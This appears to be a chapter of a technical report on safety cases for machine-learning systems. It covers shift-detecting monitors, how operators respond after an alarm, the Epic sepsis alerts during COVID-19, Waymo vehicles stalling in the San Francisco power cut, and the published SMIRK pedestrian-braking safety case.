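The likelihood ratio works only for a change that somebody has described. Luo and colleagues developed a martingale test that can detect changes in images without such a description. They train a small neural network to pick the newer of two images, one old and one new, presented in random order. If conditions have not changed, the network is right half the time, whatever its design. If it is right more often, something in the images has changed.

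After n predictions, of which S were correct, their martingale is

M = e^S / (0.5 + 0.5e)ⁿ

Each correct prediction multiplies M by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. Raising the alarm when M reaches 100 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. After each prediction, the researchers add the new image to the training data and update the network, so it can learn changes that appear only during operation. They take one image from each episode, such as a taxi run, because images from the same run are too similar to count as separate evidence.

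They tested the method in a flight simulator, with an aircraft that used a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. The old images came from mornings and afternoons, and the new ones came from the evening, in chronological order. In 100 trials, the method raised an alarm after an average of 14.5 runs and missed no shifts. An older martingale method took 161 runs on average and missed 34 shifts. A version of the older method that used features from a neural network took 37 runs on average and missed one shift. In 300 further trials without a shift, the new method gave two false alarms.

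A hardware test used a robot that floats on a granite table and docks with a visual target. The researchers covered a little more of the target with a white strip after each docking. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed to dock at episode 30. Neither of the other methods raised an alarm before the failure.

Even a perfect predictor needs 13 correct answers in a row to reach 100, so the average of 14.5 means that the network could distinguish the evening images almost at once. Weaker changes are harder to detect, because with these multipliers M tends to shrink if the network is right less than 62% of the time. If snow rose from 0.1% to 2% of the shuttle's trips and nothing else changed, the best possible predictor would be right about 51% of the time, because most pairs of trips would contain no snow. The test would probably never raise an alarm. Multipliers closer to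 1 would allow it to detect the change, but even the best choice would need about 25,000 trips.

Luo and colleagues intend the method for gradual changes over many episodes. An operator can use it to learn that the software needs improving before the next deployment, but it cannot stop a vehicle that has just met something dangerous.

### Finding the cause

An alarm is more useful if it indicates what has changed. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs several of these monitors at once on different parts of a system. In the runway example, one monitor examines the camera images and another the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line. A degraded camera should change the images much more than the aircraft's position. A new airport changes both, because the runway has a different width and the aircraft follows a different path.

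In 100 simulated trials of each shift, the image monitor detected a degraded camera after an average of 15 runs, compared with 38 for the older method. The position monitor detected a new airport after 22 runs, compared with 63. The researchers then tried different repairs and measured the squared error in the estimated position, which had been 0.17 before the change.

| Cause | No repair | Retraining with equal weight on all data | Repair for the other cause | Correct repair |
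| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degraded camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The correct repair was to replace the camera when it was the problem, and to retrain the model with more weight on recent images when the airport was new. Replacing the camera at a new airport achieved almost nothing.

Hindy and colleagues also compared monitoring with fixed maintenance over 1,000 simulated runs. When shifts occurred once every 100 runs on average, there were an average of 5.6 crashes with maintenance every 100 runs, 3.8 with maintenance every 50 runs, and none with repairs after an alarm. But maintenance every 50 runs gave a lower average error, so more frequent repairs improved typical performance without preventing the crashes soon after a shift.

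The diagnosis depends on which monitor raises its alarm first, because others often follow. When the researchers added a third monitor for brightness and changed the brightness of the images, all three eventually raised alarms, with the brightness monitor first in 89% of trials. The 1% limit on false alarms applies to each monitor separately, so the chance that at least one of the three gives a false alarm could be as high as 3%.

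### From a measured shift to an estimate of accuracy

SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the distance between operating data and training data as evidence of whether a classifier is still reliable. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, applied it to traffic signs in a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another closely. Their version works in three steps:

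1. The model assigns the sign to a class, such as "60 km/h".
2. SafeML compares the image's red, green and blue pixel values with those in the training images of that class. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one distribution have to move to match the other.
3. It estimates by resampling how often chance would produce such a distance. It marks the prediction as unreliable if this probability is 1% or less for any colour.

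A Bayesian network, which combines uncertain evidence, takes in the result along with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. In the examples, a SafeML warning raised the probability of a critical perception failure from 4% to between 42% and 54%. The vehicle would then stop relying on the sign and use a simpler form of cruise control.

The evaluation covers only a handful of signs and gives no miss rate or false alarm rate. SafeML marked two correctly classified signs as unreliable. More such errors seem likely, because the pixels of one image usually vary less than those of all the training images combined. This version is an OOD monitor because it tests one image at a time. To detect a change in the conditions as a whole, it would have to compare a window of many images with the training images.

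A window of monitor results can also provide an estimate of accuracy. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, start with the share of recent inputs that set off an OOD monitor. If a is that share, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate, the estimated share of shifted inputs is

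s = (a − f) / (1 − m − f)

The estimated accuracy is then

s × accuracy on shifted inputs + (1 − s) × accuracy on familiar inputs

For the illustrative shuttle, the same approach gives a failure probability. In city B, the snow monitor with m = 10% and f = 5% raises an alarm on 6.7% of trips, which gives the correct value of s, (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 2%. But if a dirty lens had raised the false alarm rate to 6%, the formula would put snow at 1.3% of city A's trips instead of 0.1%, and the estimated failure probability would be about five times too high.

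Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on five image data sets with known changes. Its accuracy estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When shifts were common, this was often ten times better than assuming that accuracy had stayed the same. When shifts were rare, the method improved little or not at all on that assumption. Most tests used batches of images that were either all familiar or all shifted, and errors were much larger when batches mixed the two.

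The method requires a known accuracy on shifted inputs, so it depends on having examples of the kind of shift the system will meet. One of the models tested, which outlines polyps in colonoscopy images, succeeded on 87% of familiar images, but on 71%, 74% and 33% of images from three other collections. An estimate based on either of the first two of these collections would be far too optimistic for the third.

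They also assigned costs to the polyp model's outcomes, using US medical prices as an illustration. Running the model without a monitor became more expensive than having a doctor check every image when about 40% of the images were shifted. If a doctor checked only the images that set off the monitor, this happened at about 90%. The estimated costs were close to the true costs with the monitor, but much too low without it when shifts were common.

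### Harmful and harmless shifts

A large enough sample will reveal almost any difference, including many that have no effect on safety. Rabanser and colleagues found that MNIST's official training and test images differed because people had drawn the digit 6 at a slightly different angle. This difference did not harm the classifier, and neither did a larger one in another collection, where the old images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other.

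To find out whether a shift is harmful, they train a second classifier to separate old images from new ones. They select the images it most confidently identifies as new, have someone label them, and check the original model's accuracy on them. This required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images in the sample. Because these images are the most unusual ones, poor accuracy on them is a warning and does not measure accuracy on the new data as a whole.

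This check works for frequent errors such as wrong labels, but it can easily miss rare, dangerous failures. If the illustrative failure probability in snow is 10⁻³, the shuttle's operator would have a 95% chance of finding no dangerous failure in 50 snowy trips. The weighted sum is more useful for these failures. If five trips in every 100 changed from dry to rainy, the failure probability would rise by 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. The extra snow in city B adds 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 42 times as much, although it affects fewer trips. An operator with a failure probability for each condition can therefore set alarms according to the added risk and tolerate large changes in harmless conditions.

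### Tracking errors directly

If the correct answers become available, engineers can monitor the error rate itself. In 2021, Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed calculating a lower confidence bound on the current error rate that remains valid after every new result, and raising an alarm when that bound exceeds the old rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Changes that don't affect the error rate then cause few alarms.

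Serious errors are rare, so detecting a change from them takes many trips. Suppose the shuttle's operator applies the likelihood-ratio test to dangerous failures instead of snowy trips. Detecting the rise in their rate from 2.89 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ per trip would take about 270,000 trips, during which the shuttle would fail dangerously about six times. Minor errors provide faster evidence. If needless hard braking rose from 1% to 3% of trips, the same test would take about 520 trips. But the operator would have to show that hard braking and dangerous failures increase together.

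Luo and colleagues give another reason to monitor inputs as well as performance. Performance may stay good while conditions worsen and then collapse, as when a bolt slowly loosens and finally falls out. Other parts of a well-designed system may also compensate for a component's errors until they no longer can.

Labels often arrive late. If staff need 30 days to review each trip, the alarm comes 30 days later than with immediate labels. If they review only a random 5% of trips, the test for hard braking takes about 10,400 trips instead of 520. Some systems can label their own earlier predictions. For example, the shuttle could check its classification of a distant object against what its sensors show up close, though this would not reveal objects it never detected.

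When no labels arrive, operators can watch the inputs and estimate accuracy from them, as Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues do. This method cannot detect a pure concept shift like the one from worn tyres, because the inputs look the same as before. To detect that, operators would need another measurement, such as the actual stopping distance.

### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital system from the health records company Epic, uses patient records to warn staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its operating conditions changed suddenly in 2020 with the arrival of COVID-19. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the number of alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, counting at most one per patient per day.

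| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses had reported that there were too many. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*.

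The share of patients with an alert would have given an earlier warning than the number of alerts. One week after the first case, the number of alerts was slightly lower than before, but the share had risen to 10.6%, after staying between 8.5% and 9.6% for the previous nine weeks. Monitoring the share might have prompted an investigation about two weeks before the hospital acted, although it would not have identified the cause.

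Part of the increase came from a change in the mix of patients, because hospitals cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. This cannot explain the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%, compared with the actual 21%. COVID-19 patients were often severely ill, so many of the additional alerts may have been justified. Digital Health Insights also describes a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. Wong and colleagues found a greater burden on staff, but they did not measure accuracy, so their figures do not show that the model made more mistakes.

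The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model had an AUROC of 63% (50% is chance) when evaluated on Michigan patients from December 2018 to October 2019. A shift detector that used those months as its reference would have treated this poor performance as normal.

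## What the system and its operators do after an alarm

A monitor reduces risk only if a useful response follows its alarm. Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy that developers prepare when they deploy a learned model. It sets out what to do immediately after an alarm, how to assess the alarm's impact, and how to correct the cause. The immediate action may have to start within a fraction of a second, while correcting the cause can take months.

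The table lists the main responses, with rough times for the illustrative shuttle.

| Response | Time to take effect | What it needs | When it adds danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Under 1 second | A separately tested controller and sensors that still work | The switch comes in mid-manoeuvre, or the simpler controller can't handle the scene |
| Slow down or leave a wider gap | 1–3 seconds | Warning before the hazard is too close | Traffic behind is much faster |
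| Stop in a safe place | 5–60 seconds | A suitable place nearby and enough control to reach it | The shuttle stops in a traffic lane or blocks an ambulance |
| Hand over to a person | Seconds to minutes | Someone who is attentive, informed and connected | The person is distracted, or many vehicles ask at once |
| Suspend service | Minutes to hours | Someone with authority to decide, and a way to bring the vehicles in | Vehicles stop wherever they happen to be |
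| Repair or retrain | Weeks to months | Data about the cause, and tests of the new version | The new version fails where the old one worked |

An operator can combine these responses. The shuttle might slow down at the first sign of snow, stop in a bay once the detector confirms it, and wait there for instructions. Slowing down for a false alarm causes little disruption, so it can have a lower threshold than stopping.

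### The time budget

A response prevents harm only if all its steps finish in time:

detection time + decision time + action time < time until harm

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 30 km/h and its sensors can pick out a fallen tree from 40 m. On a dry road, braking at 4 m/s² takes 8.7 m. The remaining 31 m give the shuttle 3.8 seconds to detect the tree and decide to brake. On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.15, braking takes 24 m, which leaves only 2.0 seconds. If the shuttle had already slowed to 15 km/h because of the snow, it would have 8.2 seconds.

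Slow responses also have a time limit. If the operator needs 200 trips to detect that city A's weather has become like city B's, and then 30 days to retrain the software, the shuttle makes about 1,700 trips at the higher risk. With the illustrative figures, the chance of a dangerous failure during those trips is 3.7%. The operator therefore needs a faster response, such as suspending service in snow, to use until the software is retrained.

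### How quickly drivers take over

Some cars drive themselves until they reach a limit, then signal the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collects 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. They range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026).

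Much of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. In one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, people braked for a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds, probably because they saw no need to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, or when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

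*The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* measured the delay when drivers were asked to take over after the car had drifted 1.5 m off course. Drivers with no other task had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds and needed 4.16 seconds to reach a safe position. Drivers busy with another task took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds on average to put their hands on the wheel. Those watching videos needed 4.74 seconds to reach a safe position, and those reading news needed 4.96.

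A safety case can't rely on average takeover times, because some drivers take much longer than most. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was typically 12.3% above the median. If individual times follow a lognormal distribution (a common model for skewed data) with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, one driver in 100 needs more than 7.4 seconds. On the same assumptions, about one in 600 needs more than ten seconds, a budget that an earlier review considered adequate.

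Liang and colleagues find that drivers take over better when they have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when they have far more. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The review proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, though this still needs testing.

The evidence on takeovers also has an operational profile, because it was collected under particular conditions. Nearly all of the 129 studies used driving simulators, and their participants probably expected something to happen. Many experiments also assign a single non-driving task, whereas drivers on a real journey can switch between several. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, tested 32 people in a simulator and found that varied tasks and frequent switching significantly affected their takeovers. An average from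 a simulator may therefore poorly predict how a driver takes over on a long, uneventful journey.

### Switching to a simpler controller

If a person can't respond in time, the vehicle needs an automatic fallback. Control engineers have long paired a complex controller with a simpler one that they can verify more thoroughly. The system has to switch to the simpler controller while that controller can still bring the vehicle back to a safe state.

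Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, apply this idea to how an automated car perceives its surroundings. Their design has two monitors:

- The function monitor compares the objects that several learned models report within a safety zone around the car. If the models disagree too much, a vote excludes the outlier.
- The anomaly monitor looks for objects or behaviour unlike the training data. If it finds any, the car switches to a method without machine learning, which groups laser measurements into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

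The car can also make an emergency stop. If it cannot resolve the problem, staff at a remote centre can change its driving mode, stop it, drive it remotely or send someone. An alarm from either monitor also starts a recording that developers can use for retraining.

The researchers tested each monitor separately with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. They placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the ID.3's path. The camera model detected a truck but the lidar model detected no vehicle, so the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. They then had a person lie on the ground, and the anomaly monitor stopped the car. After they retrained the perception model on the recording, it recognised the person and the anomaly monitor no longer raised an alarm.

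These demonstrations provide no miss rate or false alarm rate. The test used only two models, so it could not show a majority vote identifying the one that was wrong. Aslam and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet validated the switch to the fallback method. This is a serious gap because a person lying on the road may not fit a cylinder meant for someone standing, so the fallback could fail in the same scene that triggered it. Heavy snow might also disrupt the laser measurements that both the lidar model and the fallback use.

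### Remote staff during the San Francisco power cut

The shuttle has no driver, so its requests for help go to remote staff who look after many vehicles. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its vehicles to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a vehicle sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for an answer.

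In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some vehicles remained at dark junctions, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

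The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than vehicles. It also reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

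Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. CBS News attributes the stops to lost mobile connections, but Waymo, in its filing, attributes them to the surge in requests and does not mention lost connections.

The design worked well in isolation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, power cuts are rare but expected, and they affect many traffic lights at once. A test of one vehicle at one dark light could not have revealed the problem, because the vehicle's request would have received a quick answer.

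Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose an operator runs 100 shuttles with two remote staff, who each take one minute on average to answer a request. If each shuttle normally sends one request every two hours, staff receive 50 requests an hour and can handle 120. If requests arrive at random, the average wait is about 13 seconds.

In a power cut, each shuttle might reach a dark traffic light after every ten minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 120 requests an hour, so each shuttle gets one answer every 50 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and stands at a dark light for the other 40. About 80 of the 100 shuttles would be standing in the street at any moment, and the operator would need at least ten staff to keep up.

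Stanford CIS points out that some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. Clearing them may require moving certain vehicles first, which is difficult if the system treats each one separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that vehicles there ask for help less often. Both measures address the surge, but other events could cause a similar one. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Waymo vehicles have also been involved in gridlock during an event whose date was known in advance, the Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*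 (2026) reports that the city's mayor responded in July 2026 by calling for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

### Suspending service and repairing the system

Suspending service removes the risk from further trips if the vehicles can leave the road safely. The operator must then decide when a repair is good enough to resume. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its vehicles drove into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and resumed freeway service in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

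On 5 November, three Waymo vehicles entered another construction zone. Six days later, California banned the company's driverless vehicles from its freeways until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

A repaired system needs new evidence from the conditions in which the old version failed. It also needs tests in ordinary conditions, because retraining can change behaviour that used to be safe. The operator can then resume service in stages, as with a new system.

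### Procedures that act before an alarm

Airlines make many safety decisions before a flight encounters any danger. For example, their weather minima set the worst conditions in which a crew may attempt a landing. In a standard instrument landing, the crew can typically descend to 60 m above the runway, but they must break off the approach if they can't see the runway or its lights by then. With this rule, they don't have to weigh a delay against a risk in the last seconds of a flight.

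The minima can also depend on the captain's experience. Under US airline rules, captains with fewer than 100 hours in command of an aircraft type must add 100 feet and half a mile of visibility to the normal landing limits.

Dispatch checks take place before departure. In US scheduled airline service, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for releasing a flight. They check the forecast and the fuel, and they check any faulty equipment against a list of what is allowed to be out of order. If the forecast for the destination is poor, the plan has to include an alternative airport and enough fuel to reach it.

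A twin-engined airliner normally has to stay within 60 minutes' flight, on one engine, of a suitable airport. An airline needs special approval to fly a route that goes further away, so it has to plan the fallback before it can use the route.

The shuttle's operator could adopt similar rules. It could set a stricter visibility limit for the first 1,000 trips in city B, and approve a route only if it has a stopping bay every 250 m, which is 30 seconds of travel at 30 km/h. Before each departure, a dispatcher could check that the bays are clear and that enough remote staff are on duty. These rules do not depend on the shuttle recognising danger in time, but somebody must check the conditions and refuse a departure when necessary.

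### The risk that remains in city B

Suppose the shuttle runs in all weather in city B. Its monitor detects 90% of snowy trips, and the response then prevents 95% of the dangerous failures that would otherwise have occurred. Dry and rainy trips contribute 1.88 × 10⁻⁶ to the illustrative failure probability, and snowy trips would contribute 20 × 10⁻⁶ without the monitor. The remaining risk per trip is

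1.88 × 10⁻⁶ + 20 × 10⁻⁶ × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 4.8 × 10⁻⁶

This is 78% lower than the original 2.19 × 10⁻⁵. But the calculation assumes that the monitor is as likely to detect a snowy trip on which the shuttle would fail as any other snowy trip.

The shuttle would fail on one snowy trip in 1,000 and the monitor misses 100 in 1,000, so every failing trip could be among the missed ones. This might happen if snow on the lens hid the pedestrian from the driving model and the snowfall from the monitor. The table shows how the total risk depends on the share of failing trips that the monitor detects. In every row, the monitor detects 90% of all snowy trips.

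| Share of failing snowy trips detected | Failure probability per trip |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50% | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0% | 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the last row, the monitor and the response made no difference. The operator therefore has to show that the monitor's misses are independent of the shuttle's failures, or measure how often they coincide. Dario and colleagues' runway tests show that the two can be linked, because heavy noise disrupted both their detector and the monitor that relied on its output.

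Real trips would provide too few failures to measure this, but the operator could use a simulator. A million simulated snowy trips would produce about 1,000 dangerous failures, and the operator could count how many set off the alarm early enough. If 900 did, the detection rate on failing trips would lie between about 88% and 92%, with 95% confidence. The simulator would have to reproduce the causes that affect both the driving model and the monitor. Also using a roadside weather station would reduce the dependence between the two.

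The response itself can cause harm on trips that would have been safe. Suppose the monitor also gives a false alarm on 5% of trips without snow, and one needless stop in 10,000 leads to a dangerous event, such as a car hitting the shuttle from behind. These stops would add about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the risk per trip in either city. With the monitor, city B's total would be 9.7 × 10⁻⁶, still less than half of the original, but city A's would rise from 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.0 × 10⁻⁶.

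### How false alarms change people's responses

People may stop responding to an alarm that is usually false. In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about nine people in ten answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If remote staff did the same with the snow monitor in city B, where 27% of alarms are true, they would ignore nearly three-quarters of the true ones. The remaining risk would then be 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per trip instead of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, not counting any harm from needless stops.

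Organisations may also switch off an alarm. In August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam, and 228 people died. A ground-based system could have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low, but the US aviation authority had disabled it around the airport to reduce nuisance alarms. The NTSB listed that decision among the contributing factors. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts for a similar reason, although nobody has shown that the pause harmed patients.

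Frequent false alarms do not always have this effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied nearly 500 alerts about possible collisions in US air traffic control, almost half of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no less likely to respond to the true ones. They could check each alert against the aircraft on their screens, which is harder for remote staff who are told only that a shuttle has met an "unfamiliar scene". The shuttle's operator could send camera images and the reason for the alarm with each request, and record the share of correct alarms that staff act on. The residual-risk calculation should include that share, since leaving it out amounts to assuming that staff act on every alarm.

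## Joining profile, limits, detection and procedures in one safety argument

A monitor that detects that a bus is unfamiliar is little help if the shuttle then stops on a level crossing, so the operator's safety case has to join the separate measures. It breaks the main claim, that the shuttle is acceptably safe on its route in city B, into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute.

### The claims and their defeaters

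A defeater is a fact that would make a claim false or stop the evidence from supporting it. Engineers look for defeaters because the people who collect the evidence usually expect the claim to be true.

| Claim | Evidence for the shuttle | Possible defeaters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The domain is stated | A written ODD with measurable ranges, and a rule that unlisted conditions are outside it | The shuttle depends on something nobody listed, such as satellite positioning |
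| The profile fits the intended use and includes rare conditions | Weather records, a survey of the route, hazard analysis, near-miss reports | A new late-night timetable; a broad category that hides a change inside it |
| Risk inside the domain is bounded | Failure-free trips, weighted test results, an upper bound on the failure probability | Unrecorded failures; trips that were not independent; software that has changed since |
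| Departures from the domain are detected | Miss rates and false alarm rates, measured separately on trips where the shuttle would fail | The same snow blinds the monitor and the driving model |
| Responses work | Timed stops, staff drills with many requests at once, the share of alarms that staff act on | A power cut that affects every shuttle; no safe place to stop |
| The claims are rechecked in service | Measurements with thresholds, and a named person who can suspend service | Staff relax a threshold after a quiet year |

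Strong evidence for one claim can make up for weak evidence for another. Suppose the operator wants snow to add at most 10⁻⁶ to the illustrative failure probability per trip in city B, where 2% of trips would be snowy. With no evidence about driving in snow, the operator has to assume that the shuttle fails on every snowy trip that goes ahead. The snow detector can then miss at most one snowy trip in 20,000 (10⁻⁶/0.02), which no detector is likely to achieve. After 3,000 failure-free test trips in snow, the operator can assume a failure probability of 10⁻³ instead, and the detector can miss up to 5% of snowy trips. So it is worth testing a system in conditions that its ODD forbids.

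Doubts about the claims add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six claims, the chance that all six are true could be as low as 70%. To be 95% confident in all of them together, without assuming that the doubts are independent, the assessor needs more than 99% confidence in each.

Dong and colleagues derive the required bound on risk, which the table does not give, from a safety target for the whole system. They propose to justify that target by comparison with human performance or with systems that do not use AI. They identify hazards with a HAZOP study, in which a team asks what would happen if each function came too late, too early or not at all. They then draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that lead to each hazard. For example, the shuttle might hit a pedestrian only when both its camera model and a separate radar miss the person. If the radar misses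 one person in 100 and the two misses are independent, the camera model may fail 100 times as often as the target allows for the collision.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Few developers publish a complete safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They also released the system's code and data. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence, from safety requirements to a log of known errors.

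The researchers deliberately chose a very small ODD:

- a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, through open green fields
- clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors
- a speed of at most 70 km/h and no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h

Within this domain, SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It works as follows:

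1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is less than four seconds, the object detector YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If the detector finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the object resembles the pedestrians in the training data.
4. A set of rules rejects physically impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
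5. If the system is still confident, it applies full braking.

SMIRK's OOD monitor, an autoencoder, runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can prevent braking but never start it. Borg and colleagues justify this design with their hazard analysis. A missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for a traffic cone, the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. This reasoning depends on the driver watching the road, which the driver in Uber's fatal crash was not doing.

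The team generated all its images in the simulator, with eight human figures and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, that stood for everything else. The scenarios cover a grid of speeds, angles and distances. The mix of figures roughly matches the victims of fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, with more women added for fairness. This mix is not an operational profile, because it does not show how often a car would meet each kind of person.

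### What SMIRK's monitor gained and lost

Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new images. The table shows the results against four of the performance requirements.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
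| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The monitor reduced them from 330 to 23 and rejected every basic shape, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but their test allowed two or more misses in 3% of runs of five images, while the written requirement allows them in only 1%. SMIRK meets the 1% limit only without the monitor.

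The test images contained a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. In the published counts, the monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them (92%) were of the road worker. The autoencoder was trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so work clothes were probably too different from those in its training images. If the three figures appeared equally often at each distance, SMIRK missed the road worker in 8% to 9% of his images within 50 m, which is above the 7% limit, although the average over all three figures is well below it. Another requirement is that SMIRK must recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

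This did not show up in an earlier test with a woman in casual clothes and a man in business-casual clothes, where the monitor added only 20 misses. A road worker on a country road is a rare but expected condition, yet the monitor responded to him much as it did to a cone.

The error rates for single images don't directly give the risk per encounter, because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in later images, so one mistake can last for the whole approach. The researchers therefore also tested the complete system. They chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians so that every pair of settings, such as a child at a long distance, occurred at least once. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its original speed of 16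 m/s. SMIRK never braked for a basic shape.

Four of the 25 scenarios involved the road worker. Even if those four had been a random sample, four successes would rule out only failure probabilities above about 53%, at 95% confidence. The full set of 25 can't be used to estimate SMIRK's overall failure probability either, because the researchers picked the scenarios for coverage.

### Gaps in the SMIRK case

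Borg and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The simulator contains only what they put into it, so the model was exposed to hardly any variety in non-pedestrian objects. All the shapes gave the same simple radar signal. The monitor is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 m away. SMIRK also has trouble detecting people who are partly outside the picture, and missed 22% of them with the monitor in use.

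The claim that the system detects departures has little support. The first version of the autoencoder processed the whole image and detected large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not distinguish shapes from pedestrians. The final version processes only the area around the detected object. As a result, no component in the published design checks whether it is dark or foggy, or whether there is other traffic.

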